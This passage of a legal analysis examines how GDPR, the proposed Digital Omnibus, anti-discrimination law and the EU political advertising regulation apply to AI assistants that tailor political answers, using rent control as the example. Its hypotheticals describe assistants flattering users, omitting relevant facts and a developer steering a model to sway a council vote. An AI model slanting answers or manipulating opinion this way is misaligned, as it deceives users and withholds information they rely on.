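Article 9(2)(d) gives political parties an exception that ordinary companies lack. It lets non-profit bodies with a political aim process data about members, former members and people in regular contact with them, within their legitimate activities and with safeguards. A party's chatbot could use this exception to help members find a branch meeting, but it wouldn't cover a stranger who visits the chatbot once, because that person isn't in regular contact with the party. Article 9(2)(g) also lets governments create exceptions by law for reasons of substantial public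 interest. If the chatbot gives all visitors the same argument, it doesn't need their political opinions, though any chats it keeps may still contain them. If its messages count as political advertising, a stricter EU consent rule can also apply.

### Fairness, access, objection and automated decisions

Article 5 requires processing to be fair. In *Guidelines 4/2019 on data protection by design*, the Data Protection Board says this bans processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person. Secretly slanting answers towards a user's presumed politics looks unexpected and misleading. This may be the best argument for restricting tailoring that falls outside Article 9, because the fairness principle covers all personal data. But the principle is vague, and a company would reply that it concerns how the company handles data, not whether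 its account of rent control is balanced.

Under Article 15, users can obtain a copy of their personal data and learn what the company uses it for. This includes labels the software has assigned, so a user could discover a stored note such as "opposes housing regulation", have it corrected if it is wrong, and often have it deleted. The right is much less useful when the software guesses a user's politics without storing the guess, because a copy of the chat won't show what answer a progressive would have received.

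Users can also object under Article 21 when the company relies on legitimate interest. They have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. For direct marketing, which can include a party's messages, the right is unconditional. If the company relies on consent, users can withdraw it instead. Users can exercise either right only if they know about the tailoring, and they usually have no reason to suspect it when the system has inferred their opinions.

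Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, typically an automatic refusal of credit. The Court reads "decision" broadly. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But an answer about rent control doesn't grant or refuse the user anything, and one slanted answer probably doesn't affect them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

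In *Statement 2/2019*, the Data Protection Board said that profiling people for targeted campaign messages may have similarly significant effects in certain circumstances. A chatbot that discouraged one party's supporters from voting would probably meet that test. It is harder to argue that tailoring ordinary arguments would, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured only a small effect from tailoring, though a court might consider the effect of the whole conversation. If Article 22 did apply, the company would generally need explicit consent to use political opinions. It would also have to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, as the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused mobile phone contract.

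### What consent leaves untouched

Article 9 governs how a company uses a person's political opinions, so it permits one-sided answers if the user agreed to that use. Suppose a company asks a conservative user at sign-up, in plain language, whether they want answers that reflect their political views. The user agrees, can withdraw consent at any time, and would get the same service if they refused. The assistant then tells them that rent control discourages building but never mentions that it keeps tenants in their homes. The GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't prohibit this answer either, because it covers data about people, not statements about housing.

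Yet one-sided facts made people more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Consent doesn't make the omitted facts less important, and people can't know when they sign up which facts they will miss. A regulator might argue that consent is informed only if the company warned people that answers would omit relevant facts. That would improve the wording of the consent screen, but the company still wouldn't have to give balanced answers. An assistant that slants its answers the same way for everyone also falls outside Article 9, because it doesn't use anyone's political opinions.

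The law can also block useful tailoring. An assistant that remembers that a user is conservative and uses this to make the case for rent control easier to follow needs the same exception as one that uses it to flatter the user. A company that wants to avoid the risk may stop doing both. That would be reasonable if the aim is to keep political profiles out of companies' hands, but people who want to understand the other side would get less help.

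### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, listed as COM(2025) 837 in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package still needs the approval of the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, to become law. A leaked draft would have protected most types of sensitive data only if they directly revealed a characteristic, which would have undone much of *OT*. The Commission dropped that idea before publishing the proposal.

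Two other proposals survived. A new Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI. A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception for sensitive data in the same context. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting both and describes the second as covering sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. But the proposed wording also mentions the "operation" of AI systems, so a company might try to apply the exception to live chats.

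The exception would be a poor fit for deliberate political conditioning. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, it should not apply where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, and such a company has to use the existing exceptions, such as explicit consent. In another note, the Council's presidency describes the exception as limited to companies that do not aim to process sensitive data but end up with some anyway. A memory feature that reuses political opinions on purpose would not meet that condition.

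The case of inferred opinions is less clear, because a company could argue that political clues in chats are leftover data covered by the exception. Under the February draft, it would then have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any it identifies in its datasets, system or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it would have to protect the data "from being used to produce outputs" and from disclosure. Applied to a live chat, the condition on outputs would come close to banning political conditioning, which uses an opinion to produce an output.

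The Council's position changed several times during 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the definition of personal data and the structure of Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the governments also rejected Article 88c in their draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A vote planned for late June didn't happen because Germany and seven other countries wanted more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

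The governments agreed on their negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It also brings back the legitimate-interest rule for AI, now as Article 88bis.

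KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary of the position, describes a narrow exception that allows sensitive data in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if it can't, keep them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. An answer that leans against rent control because the user seems conservative uses the user's political opinion without displaying it. If the final law prohibits only the display, an assistant could comply and still condition its answers on political opinions.

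Observers disagree about how far Article 88bis goes. noyb, the privacy rights group Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make processing automatically lawful whenever it happens "in the context of AI", with virtually no restrictions. KIberblick writes that the balancing test remains because it is part of legitimate interest under Article 6, and that the right to object would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), also says Article 6 and the right to object remain in place, though he calls the legal basis shaky.

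KIberblick's reading seems closer to how Article 6 works, but noyb has a point that an AI-specific rule could encourage companies and courts to assume that the balance favours the company. The disagreement matters less for political opinions, because even an automatic basis under Article 6 would not supply an exception under Article 9. It would matter more for a question about hunting or a loaded phrase, if courts decided that these are not sensitive data.

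The proposal also affects the rights that users would need to find out whether an assistant tailors its answers to them. The Commission wanted to treat access requests as abusive when people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. This could cause problems for a journalist who requests their own file to investigate how an assistant classifies people. The February draft instead required the company to show abusive intent. According to KIberblick, the October position would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests.

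Parliament has not yet adopted its position. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on users' rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed many amendments, including more than 1,000 on privacy that noyb's *Ranking* analyses. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

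That is later than the heads of government wanted. In March they called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an earlier draft of the position. Opponents are still trying to change the outcome. On 19 November 2026, LDH published a coalition's appeal, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), which urges lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. As of early December, the existing Article 9 applies in full.

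## Anti-discrimination law

The GDPR governs what a company does with data about a user's political opinions, while anti-discrimination law governs how the company treats people who hold those opinions. A user who validly consented to the use of the data might therefore still have a claim if the company served them worse than others. But many legal systems don't prohibit discrimination based on political opinion when companies sell or give away services. Where the law does prohibit it, the user usually has to show worse treatment, which is difficult if users on both political sides like the answers they got.

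### Where the law protects political opinion

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination based on "political or any other opinion", and Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has similar wording. But the Convention binds states, and Article 14 applies only to the enjoyment of other Convention rights. Protocol 12 extends the ban beyond those rights in the countries that have ratified it, but it too mainly covers public authorities, and the United Kingdom has not ratified it. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice has let people rely on Article 21 against private employers, but in a field that an EU directive already covered.

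No EU directive bans discrimination by political opinion in services. A 2000 directive bans race discrimination at work and in goods and services. A 2004 directive, which EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 2004/113* summarises, extends equal treatment of men and women to goods and services. Another 2000 directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. A user who objects to an AI system conditioning answers on their political opinions therefore has to look to national or local law.

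Northern Ireland's anti-discrimination law is unusually broad because of its history of conflict between communities divided by both religion and politics. *The Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998* applies to anyone who serves the public "for payment or not", so it can cover a free assistant. Northern Irish courts have defined a political opinion as one about the conduct of government or matters of public policy. It need not be linked to a party, so a view on rent control would qualify. A tribunal has also accepted a claimant's "socialist world view" as a political opinion, according to Legal-Island's *Gary McClean v Waterside Neighbourhood Partnership [2017]*. The Order doesn't protect opinions that approve of violence for political ends in Northern Ireland.

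The Dutch *General Equal Treatment Act*, available in English from Legislationline, also covers discrimination based on political opinion in services, as do laws in Belgium and France. In the United States, the Human Rights Act in the Council of the District of Columbia's *Code of the District of Columbia* protects "political affiliation".

| Place | Statute | Politics covered | Scope for services |
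|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998 | Opinions on government or public policy | Refusal, or worse quality, manner or terms |
| Netherlands | General Equal Treatment Act | Political opinion | Offering services, giving access to them and carrying out contracts for them |
| Belgium | Anti-Discrimination Act of 10 May 2007 | Political conviction | Access to services and their supply |
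| France | Law 2008-496; Penal Code, Articles 225-1 and 225-2 | Political opinions | Access and supply under the 2008 law; refusal is also a crime |
| District of Columbia | Human Rights Act | Belonging to or endorsing a party | "Full and equal enjoyment" of services, online ones included |

The American federal statute on businesses open to the public covers only race, colour, religion and national origin, as Reason's *Can Places of Public Accommodation Exclude People Based on Their Politics?* explains. Volokh's *Bans on Political Discrimination in Places of Public Accommodation and Housing* lists the local laws that go further. The District of Columbia's is among the narrowest. Its highest court held in 2007 that the ban on political discrimination didn't apply when a club expelled a member for his general political beliefs. An assistant that reacted to "I'm a Republican" could break this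 law, but one that reacted to "I want the government out of the housing market" could not. Seattle's law is much broader and protects any idea about the purpose or conduct of government, "whether or not characteristic of any political party". Three counties in Maryland, with over a fifth of the state's population, also protect opinions about government.

California is harder to classify. In 1982 its Supreme Court listed political affiliation among the grounds on which a business may not arbitrarily exclude people, but it didn't need to decide that point. Two federal trial courts have since taken the opposite view.

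Some American laws may also not reach online services. The Lawyers' Committee (2019), a civil rights group, found the states fairly evenly divided on whether their laws apply online, though California's and New York's do. Volokh notes that in 2019 a federal court rejected the campaign group Freedom Watch's case against Google because the District's law covered only "physical places". The District's current definition includes anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, whether or not the provider has a physical location there. Northern Ireland's Order excludes services "outside Northern Ireland", but it's unclear whether that exclusion applies when someone in Belfast uses an assistant that runs on servers in California.

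### Philosophical belief in Great Britain

England, Wales and Scotland do not ban political discrimination in services, but their Equality Act 2010 protects religion or belief, including philosophical belief. The usual test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which a manager said his employer had dismissed him for his views on climate change. A person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must also concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, be reasonably serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. The judge thought that support for a political party probably wouldn't pass, but that a belief in socialism or free-market capitalism might. Employment tribunals have since accepted democratic socialism and a belief in Scottish independence.

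Under this test, opposition to extending rent control looks like an opinion about one policy, but a deep conviction that the state should not interfere with private property might qualify. The Act could therefore protect a committed libertarian but not an ordinary Conservative voter. The position in the District of Columbia is almost the reverse, since the law there protects party affiliation but not political philosophy.

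An AI company would raise another defence in Great Britain. The Act's rules on services do not apply to a "content service", a broad term for providing material over an electronic network. Parliament included this exception to protect the editorial independence of broadcasters and online media. It is an open question whether the exception covers an assistant that writes a new answer for each user.

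### When the assistant answers only one side

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person because of a protected characteristic. A court tests for it by comparing the claimant with a real or hypothetical person, called the comparator, who lacks the characteristic but is otherwise in the same situation. Suppose an assistant gives conservatives a verdict on rent control but declines to give progressives one, as one system in Timoneda's experiment tended to do on abortion. A progressive's comparator would be a conservative who asks the same question after an otherwise similar conversation.

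The company's motive doesn't matter. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people over the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 therefore had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. This was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only meant to help pensioners. Likewise, an AI company couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had written a rule about progressives. The user would still have to show that politics, not chance, caused the refusal.

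The company might argue that it refused to give one answer but still provided the service. This argument would be weak in Northern Ireland, because the Order also requires service of the same quality, in the same manner and on the same terms as other members of the public normally get. It might work better against a criminal charge in France, where the offence is refusing a service and courts interpret criminal law strictly.

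It is less obvious that the progressive was treated worse. Progressives were treated worse if the assistant told them that it couldn't discuss rent control. But Timoneda also counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides and endorsed neither, and a court might well think that such an answer served progressives better than a verdict served conservatives.

In Great Britain, Northern Ireland and the Netherlands, a company generally can't justify direct discrimination in services by showing that it had a good reason. Belgium and France let a company justify direct discrimination based on political opinion if it shows that it had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means. The District of Columbia has a "business necessity" defence for practices that weren't intentionally discriminatory, but the company must prove that it couldn't do business without the practice. Customers'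 preferences don't count towards this defence, so a company couldn't rely on users enjoying answers that agree with them.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies equally to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without justification. For example, a company might use a filter that blocks every question containing the phrase "illegal immigrants". The filter would probably block conservatives more often. Under the Dutch Act, the company would then have to show that the filter had a legitimate aim, such as preventing abuse, and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

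The same claim would probably fail in Northern Ireland. For services, a claimant there must show that considerably fewer people of one political opinion can comply with a requirement, and that the claimant suffered because they couldn't comply. Anyone can comply by rewording their question. The *Fair Employment and Treatment Order (Amendment) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2003* introduced a more generous test, but only for employment and vocational training.

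The same regulations shifted the burden of proof for work and training. Once a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. The Dutch Act and Great Britain's Equality Act apply this rule to services too. This matters for AI because only the developer has much chance of finding out why two answers differ. In the Netherlands, a well-designed paired-user test might be enough to make the company explain the difference. In Northern Ireland, the burden in a services case stays with the user, though a judge may still draw conclusions from a difference that the company can't explain.

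### Lee v Ashers Baking Company

The best-known case on political opinion and services began in May 2014, when Gareth Lee, a gay man who volunteered with an LGBT organisation in Belfast, ordered a cake from Ashers, a bakery that iced customers' own designs. He asked for the words "Support Gay Marriage". The owners, the McArthurs, took the order, but a few days later told him that as Christians they couldn't print the slogan, and refunded his money. A district judge found discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, religious belief and political opinion, and awarded £500. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal upheld the result on sexual orientation alone.

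In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Lady Hale wrote that "the objection was to the message, not the messenger". The bakery would have sold Lee other cakes, and it would have refused a cake with this slogan to any customer, gay or heterosexual, so it hadn't discriminated on grounds of sexual orientation.

The judgment is less certain about political opinion. Lady Hale doubted that there was discrimination on this ground either, but accepted that a court might treat Lee's opinion and the slogan as inseparable. She therefore considered freedom of religion and freedom of expression. The bakery couldn't refuse to serve Lee for supporting gay marriage. But she held that the Order should not force a business to express a message it disagrees with unless there is a justification, and she found none. Lee took his case to the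 European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible in 2022 because he hadn't relied on his Convention rights in the British courts.

A developer whose assistant tailors its answers to users' politics could try to use this ruling. It might argue that it has nothing against conservatives and serves them, and only chooses what to tell them about rent control. A court that ordered it to give them the answer it gives progressives would then be dictating its speech. Politicians and teachers adjust what they say to their audience all the time, and nobody accuses them of discriminating against their listeners.

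But the bakery won because it would have refused the same cake to anyone, whereas an assistant that practises political conditioning gives different answers to people who make the same request. A closer comparison would be a baker who takes identical orders for "a cake about rent control" from two customers, guesses how each votes, and ices a different slogan on each cake. The Supreme Court distinguished between refusing a message to every customer and refusing it to a particular customer because of who they are, which is what this baker does.

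The argument about forced speech is also weaker for an AI company. The McArthurs sincerely opposed the slogan, but a company whose assistant explains the benefits of rent control to progressives can hardly claim that explaining them to conservatives would violate its conscience. Under a duty of equal treatment, the company could still choose any answer, as long as everybody got the same one. In the United States, companies could challenge such a duty under the First Amendment, which raises different questions.

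*Ashers* does help a developer whose assistant is slanted in the same way for everyone. A developer whose assistant refuses to write anyone a leaflet in favour of extending rent control is in much the same position as the bakery. Left-wing users would want such leaflets more often, but they could complain only of indirect discrimination. Writing as acting director of the rights group Liberty, Stoughton (2018) argues in *Case Comment* that the ruling is limited to its facts and shouldn't stop people from challenging refusals of service based on their sexual orientation. That seems right for political opinion too, since the Court said that a business can't turn people away for their views.

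### When both users like their answers

If the law bans only less favourable treatment, applying it to an assistant that answers everyone requires deciding which users got worse answers. For example, the assistant might tell a conservative that rent control discourages building and a progressive that it keeps tenants in their homes, and both might be pleased.

A company whose assistant flatters both parties equally could argue that it treats neither side's supporters less favourably, and some English case law supports this. In *Smith v Safeway* (1996), a supermarket dismissed a male employee for having a ponytail, which its rules allowed women to have. The Court of Appeal held that a dress code can set different rules for men and women if it is even-handed overall. The assistant might seem even-handed in the same way.

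Two cases about schools point in the other direction. Birmingham's council offered more grammar school places to boys than to girls, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that this was discrimination. It was enough that girls had less chance of something many people reasonably value, without proof that grammar schools were better. In 2017 the Court of Appeal considered Al-Hijrah, a mixed Islamic school that taught boys and girls separately from the age of nine. The lessons were equally good, but each pupil lost the chance to mix with the other sex. The court held that the school had discriminated against both girls and boys, even though both lost equally.

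The Al-Hijrah reasoning fits political conditioning well. Conservative and progressive users each miss arguments that the other hears, and if courts compare individuals rather than groups, these losses don't cancel out. However, pupils at Al-Hijrah couldn't choose to join the other class, whereas a user can ask the assistant for the other side. A court would also have to accept that what the users missed was worth having, which is easier to show for a relevant fact than for a compliment or verdict from the assistant.

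It may not matter much that the users were happy. In *Shamoon* (2003), an employment case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that someone suffers a detriment if a reasonable worker would or might see the treatment as a disadvantage. The person doesn't have to lose money, but an unjustified sense of grievance isn't enough. For an AI assistant, this suggests asking how a reasonable user would react on learning what other people had been told. Satisfaction is also poor evidence of good service here, since Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. If a doctor told Catholic patients only about the risks of a treatment and Protestant patients only about its benefits, both groups might leave happy despite having had bad advice.

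Being told what one wants to hear is probably not a legal detriment in itself, but it can become one when the user loses information as a result. An answer that leaves out the effect on tenants is worse even if the user prefers it. If two users get the same facts and opposite recommendations, it is much harder to say that either was worse off. Northern Ireland's Order offers one possible benchmark, the service that is "normal" for other members of the public. A user could argue that the answer a stranger gets is normal and that theirs fell short of it. A difference in warmth alone would hardly ever be enough to show a detriment. No court has yet applied any of these cases to an AI assistant, and most of them concern sex discrimination at work or in schools, so this is a prediction about how judges would reason.

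Some laws ban different treatment rather than worse treatment, which avoids much of the problem. The Dutch Act defines direct discrimination as treating a person "op een andere wijze", or differently (Staatsblad, 2011), so a Dutch user might not need to prove that the conservative answer was worse. But the Act shifts the burden of proof for people who believe that a distinction was made to their disadvantage, so a court may still require some disadvantage. Verona, a small city in Wisconsin, bans "differential treatment" regardless of intent, according to Volokh's *No Discrimination Based on "Political Alienation"* in Reason. The ordinance protects "political alienation", which Volokh takes to be a mistake for "affiliation".

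A legislature that wanted to restrict political conditioning could copy the Dutch definition, and then it wouldn't have to decide whether agreeable answers harm people. But the rule would also cover an assistant that told a conservative everything it told a progressive and only chose an example more likely to interest the conservative.

### The four rent control cases

When a tenants' organiser asks for "the conservative reading", the answer depends on the request, not on the organiser's politics. Anyone who made the same request would get the same answer, so there is no direct discrimination. This would be true even if the assistant wrote conservative readings and refused to write progressive ones, provided it refused everybody. A user who says "I'm a conservative, so answer with that in mind" gets a different answer because of their opinion, but it's hard to call that less favourable treatment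 if a progressive could get the equivalent.

A claim is easier to prove when the system has remembered the user's opinion, because the stored opinion may appear in the company's records. In Northern Ireland, the user's wish to keep the government out of the housing market is a political opinion, so the claim would depend on whether the answer was worse. In the District of Columbia, the same user's claim would probably fail before reaching that question, since being conservative isn't the same as belonging to or endorsing a party.

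When a system infers a user's political opinion, a wrong guess is no defence. *The Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998* covers a person's "supposed" political opinion, and the District's Act covers "actual or perceived" affiliation. But the user would need evidence that the system guessed at all, and didn't simply respond to the words. They could argue that "death tax" and the hunting licence stood in for conservatism, as pension age stood in for sex at the swimming pool. *Ashers*, however, describes that kind of substitute as one that corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic, and plenty of hunters aren't conservatives. Without evidence that the system treated these clues as signs of political opinion, the user would be left with a claim of indirect discrimination, which a company can justify.

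A party that sponsors a chatbot may be exempt. Northern Ireland's Order exempts services provided by or on behalf of a registered party if their "essential nature" requires the party to limit them to people with a particular opinion, or to provide them on different terms. A chatbot that helps members prepare for a party conference would qualify. The essential nature of a chatbot for the general public seems unlikely to require it to tell left-wing visitors about poorer newcomers and right-wing visitors about owners' rights. The District of Columbia lets political organisations limit admission to people who share their views, or give them preference, but that exemption doesn't mention giving different information to people already admitted. The Dutch provision on services covers businesses, public bodies and institutions in fields such as housing and education, so it may not cover a free chatbot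 that a party runs itself, but a company that runs one for the party would be acting as a business.

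## Political advertising and election rules

A party may be able to defend its chatbot against a discrimination claim, but EU law on political advertising is much stricter. If the chatbot's replies count as advertisements, the party can't use visitors' political opinions to profile them, even with their consent. The law probably doesn't cover an ordinary assistant that slants its answers towards its user's political views, unless someone designed those answers to influence a political decision.

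The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertisements that reach people in the EU, wherever the advertiser is. Most of it has applied since 10 October 2025. It governs labelling and the use of personal data but not the content of advertisements, so a one-sided or even false message about rent control can comply with it.

### What counts as political advertising

To count as political advertising under Article 3(2), a message must normally be paid for, produced by an organisation through "in-house activities", or part of a campaign under contract. It must also come from a political actor (such as a party, a candidate or an elected official) or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process.

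Recital 23, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, also includes local decisions that bind the public in general, which would cover a council's vote on extending rent control. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, includes these decisions only if the process is under way or clearly imminent. A company's campaign against rent control could therefore be political advertising in a city whose council has published a proposal, but not in a city with no such plans and no election in view.

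A party's messages qualify as political advertising more easily. Under the European Commission's draft, they count even if they aren't aimed at any vote, unless they are purely private or commercial, like a wedding announcement or a job vacancy. Nearly everything a party's chatbot tells the public about housing would count.

### Whether an ordinary answer qualifies

If no political actor is involved, a regulator has to show that an answer is both liable to influence a political decision and designed to do so. The first is easier to show. Hackenburg and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found that a conversation with AI can change political views, although they had instructed their chatbots to persuade.

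Design is much harder to show. According to Recital 23, it must be evident from factors such as the message's content, timing, sponsor and audience, and a regulator can't rely on the message's impact alone. A paired-user test might show that an assistant argues against rent control with conservatives and for it with progressives, but the cause may be training on ratings from people who liked agreeable answers. To prove design, the regulator would need evidence that outsiders can rarely access, such as a system prompt instructing the model to win votes or internal tests of which answers change voters' minds.

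The word "exclusively" still allows test results as supporting evidence. If a company learned about the slant and then strengthened it before an election, the results and that decision together might be enough. A company that knew and did nothing would have a better defence, because knowing about an effect isn't the same as designing it.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) on 8 October 2025, after the draft. They include questions for identifying political advertisements, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). The questions in the draft included whether a message is purely factual, whether it contains an endorsement, whom it targets, and whether it strengthens or weakens a political opinion. An answer advising a conservative to oppose the extension would look political on most of these questions, even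 if nobody at the company intended it to.

Another law firm, Freshfields, expects providers to have difficulty weighing so many factors at scale (*The EU's Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, 2025). Assistants make this harder because they write a new answer each time. Examining the instructions and training behind the answers would be more practical for a regulator than classifying each answer.

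However, a developer can break the rules without a sponsor. Suppose its executives want the extension to fail and have the model talk users out of supporting it before the council votes. Nobody has paid for the message, but under Recital 24, work that an organisation does on its own behalf can be political advertising. The European Commission's draft mentions companies as well as parties. The civil liberties group Liberties (2025) read the law as covering in-house messages but found the draft unclear on them.

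Under Recital 24, only the chapter on targeting applies to in-house work. The developer would have to comply with Article 18 if it used personal data to choose its arguments, but it wouldn't have to label an argument that it gave to every user. This is a large gap for anyone worried about the power of a few developers over public opinion.

A developer might also invoke Article 1(2), which exempts content under editorial responsibility, such as a newspaper's opinion column. The Regulation doesn't define editorial responsibility. A developer trains and instructs its model but doesn't select or read individual answers as an editor would, so the comparison is weak. The exemption also doesn't apply if a third party pays for the content. Article 1(3) exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. This covers a user who posts their view on rent control, but Recital 30 describes individuals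 rather than software.

The Regulation therefore doesn't normally apply to the requested, remembered or inferred cases. When the tenants' organiser asks for the conservative reading, the organiser chooses the slant. An assistant that reuses an old letter to a newspaper, or draws conclusions from a hunting licence, may cause its developer to break the GDPR, but its answer against rent control is political advertising only if the developer meant to influence the decision.

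### Campaign chatbots and Article 18

Article 18 restricts targeting techniques, which Article 3(11) defines as techniques that use personal data to address a political advertisement only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them. This definition fits a chatbot less well than a Facebook advert, because the party picks the advert's audience, while the visitor starts the conversation with a chatbot.

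If right-wing visitors read about owners' rights and left-wing visitors read about poorer newcomers, each group receives an advertisement that the other doesn't. A party could argue that it still targets nobody, since anyone may visit. But Article 18(3) suggests that choosing the message matters as well as choosing the person. It exempts a party's newsletters and similar messages to members and subscribers, but not if the party uses personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive".

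A controller may target political advertising only with data it collected from the person concerned, and only if that person gave explicit and separate consent to this use. Even then, the controller may not use special category data for profiling. Recital 77 rules out the exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR, so consent can't lift this ban. Recital 79 extends the ban to political beliefs that a controller infers from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is correct.

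For a chatbot that argues against extending rent control, the results would probably be as follows.

| How the party's chatbot chooses its argument | Probable result under Article 18 |
|---|---|
| It gives every visitor the same argument | Article 18 doesn't apply |
| It asks whether the visitor rents or owns | Lawful with separate explicit consent |
| It uses housing data that the party bought | Unlawful, because the data didn't come from the visitor |
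| It infers the visitor's politics from the chat | Unlawful, even with consent |
| It uses a political opinion the visitor stated | Unlawful if this counts as profiling |

The stated opinion is the hardest to judge. Suppose a visitor writes "I'm a conservative, so answer with that in mind". An ordinary assistant could probably adapt its answer lawfully, because the GDPR allows this with explicit consent. When a party's chatbot does the same, it looks like profiling, because the software has to predict what a conservative will find convincing to get from "conservative" to an argument about owners' rights. The party could respond that its chatbot takes visitors at their word and evaluates nothing about them. If the visitor asked what a conservative would say, the chatbot could answer without assuming anything about the visitor's own views.

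The European Data Protection Board is preparing guidelines on these rules. In a discussion paper for a stakeholder meeting on 27 March 2026, it asked how the market usually approaches "the distinction between permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling" (EDPB, 2026). The paper does not answer this question, and by early December 2026 the Board did not appear to have adopted the guidelines.

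The EDPB also asked what "equivalent alternatives" companies offer to people who refuse consent. Article 18(4) requires an alternative that lets them use the service without receiving political advertising. A news site can show them other adverts or none. A party can't easily offer such an alternative for its campaign chatbot, because most of what the chatbot produces is political advertising.

Under Article 19, a party that targets visitors lawfully must still explain which groups it is addressing, what kinds of data it uses and how AI is involved. A tenant could then learn that owners hear a different argument. The party must also publish its targeting policy and the results of an annual risk assessment.

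Data protection authorities enforce Articles 18 and 19, with fines on the same scale as the GDPR's. Berlin's authority has already applied the GDPR to German parties, finding in September 2026 that four had broken it with Facebook adverts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*.

### When a campaign pays for the assistant

If a campaign pays a company to put its argument into the company's assistant, the company becomes a publisher of political advertising. It must label the message, name the sponsor and disclose any targeting. Once the Commission has set up a public European repository for online political advertisements, the company must also make each one available there, in most cases within 72 hours.

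These duties assume that an advertisement is a fixed text. If every reply in a sponsored conversation is a separate advertisement, the company might have to publish large parts of private chats. A sensible regulator might let the company publish the sponsor's instructions to the model instead. The public would then learn more about the campaign and less about the users, but the Regulation does not provide for this.

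The labelling rules probably don't apply to a party that runs the chatbot on its own website, because it isn't paying anyone to publish. Under the European Commission's draft, this is so even if the party paid a firm to help prepare the message, although the firm has duties of its own. The Regulation also doesn't cover purely ancillary services that have no direct influence on the content, and Recital 39 gives computer services as an example. A company that supplies the underlying model might rely on this exception, but it seems a poor fit because the model generates every word of the reply. The supplier could answer that the party's instructions determine what the reply says.

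### Companies that refuse political advertising

Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, arguing that the new law made operating too complex, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026). Who Targets Me, which tracks online political adverts, blames the law's rules on targeting. It thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the law had covered only transparency and advertiser verification.

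The withdrawal affected some parties more than others. In the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election, parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online adverts. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the CDU and SPD each spent about five times as much. By the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, every party's spending was effectively zero, although a few hundred adverts ran despite Meta's ban.

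Who Targets Me concludes that the disappearance of these adverts probably affected the result in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures show which parties lost this advertising, but not how many votes it would have won them. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising has little effect on vote choices, which suggests that the adverts' disappearance had only a small effect on the result.

A strict rule on assistants could have a similar side effect if companies refused political questions instead of proving that they treat users alike. The parallel isn't exact, because a platform can turn away political advertisers without most of its users noticing, while an assistant that wouldn't discuss rent control would annoy its users. The European Commission seems aware that the advertising rules are hard to follow, since its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising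 Regulation* (2026), a meeting on 4 November, had legal clarity and easier compliance on the agenda.

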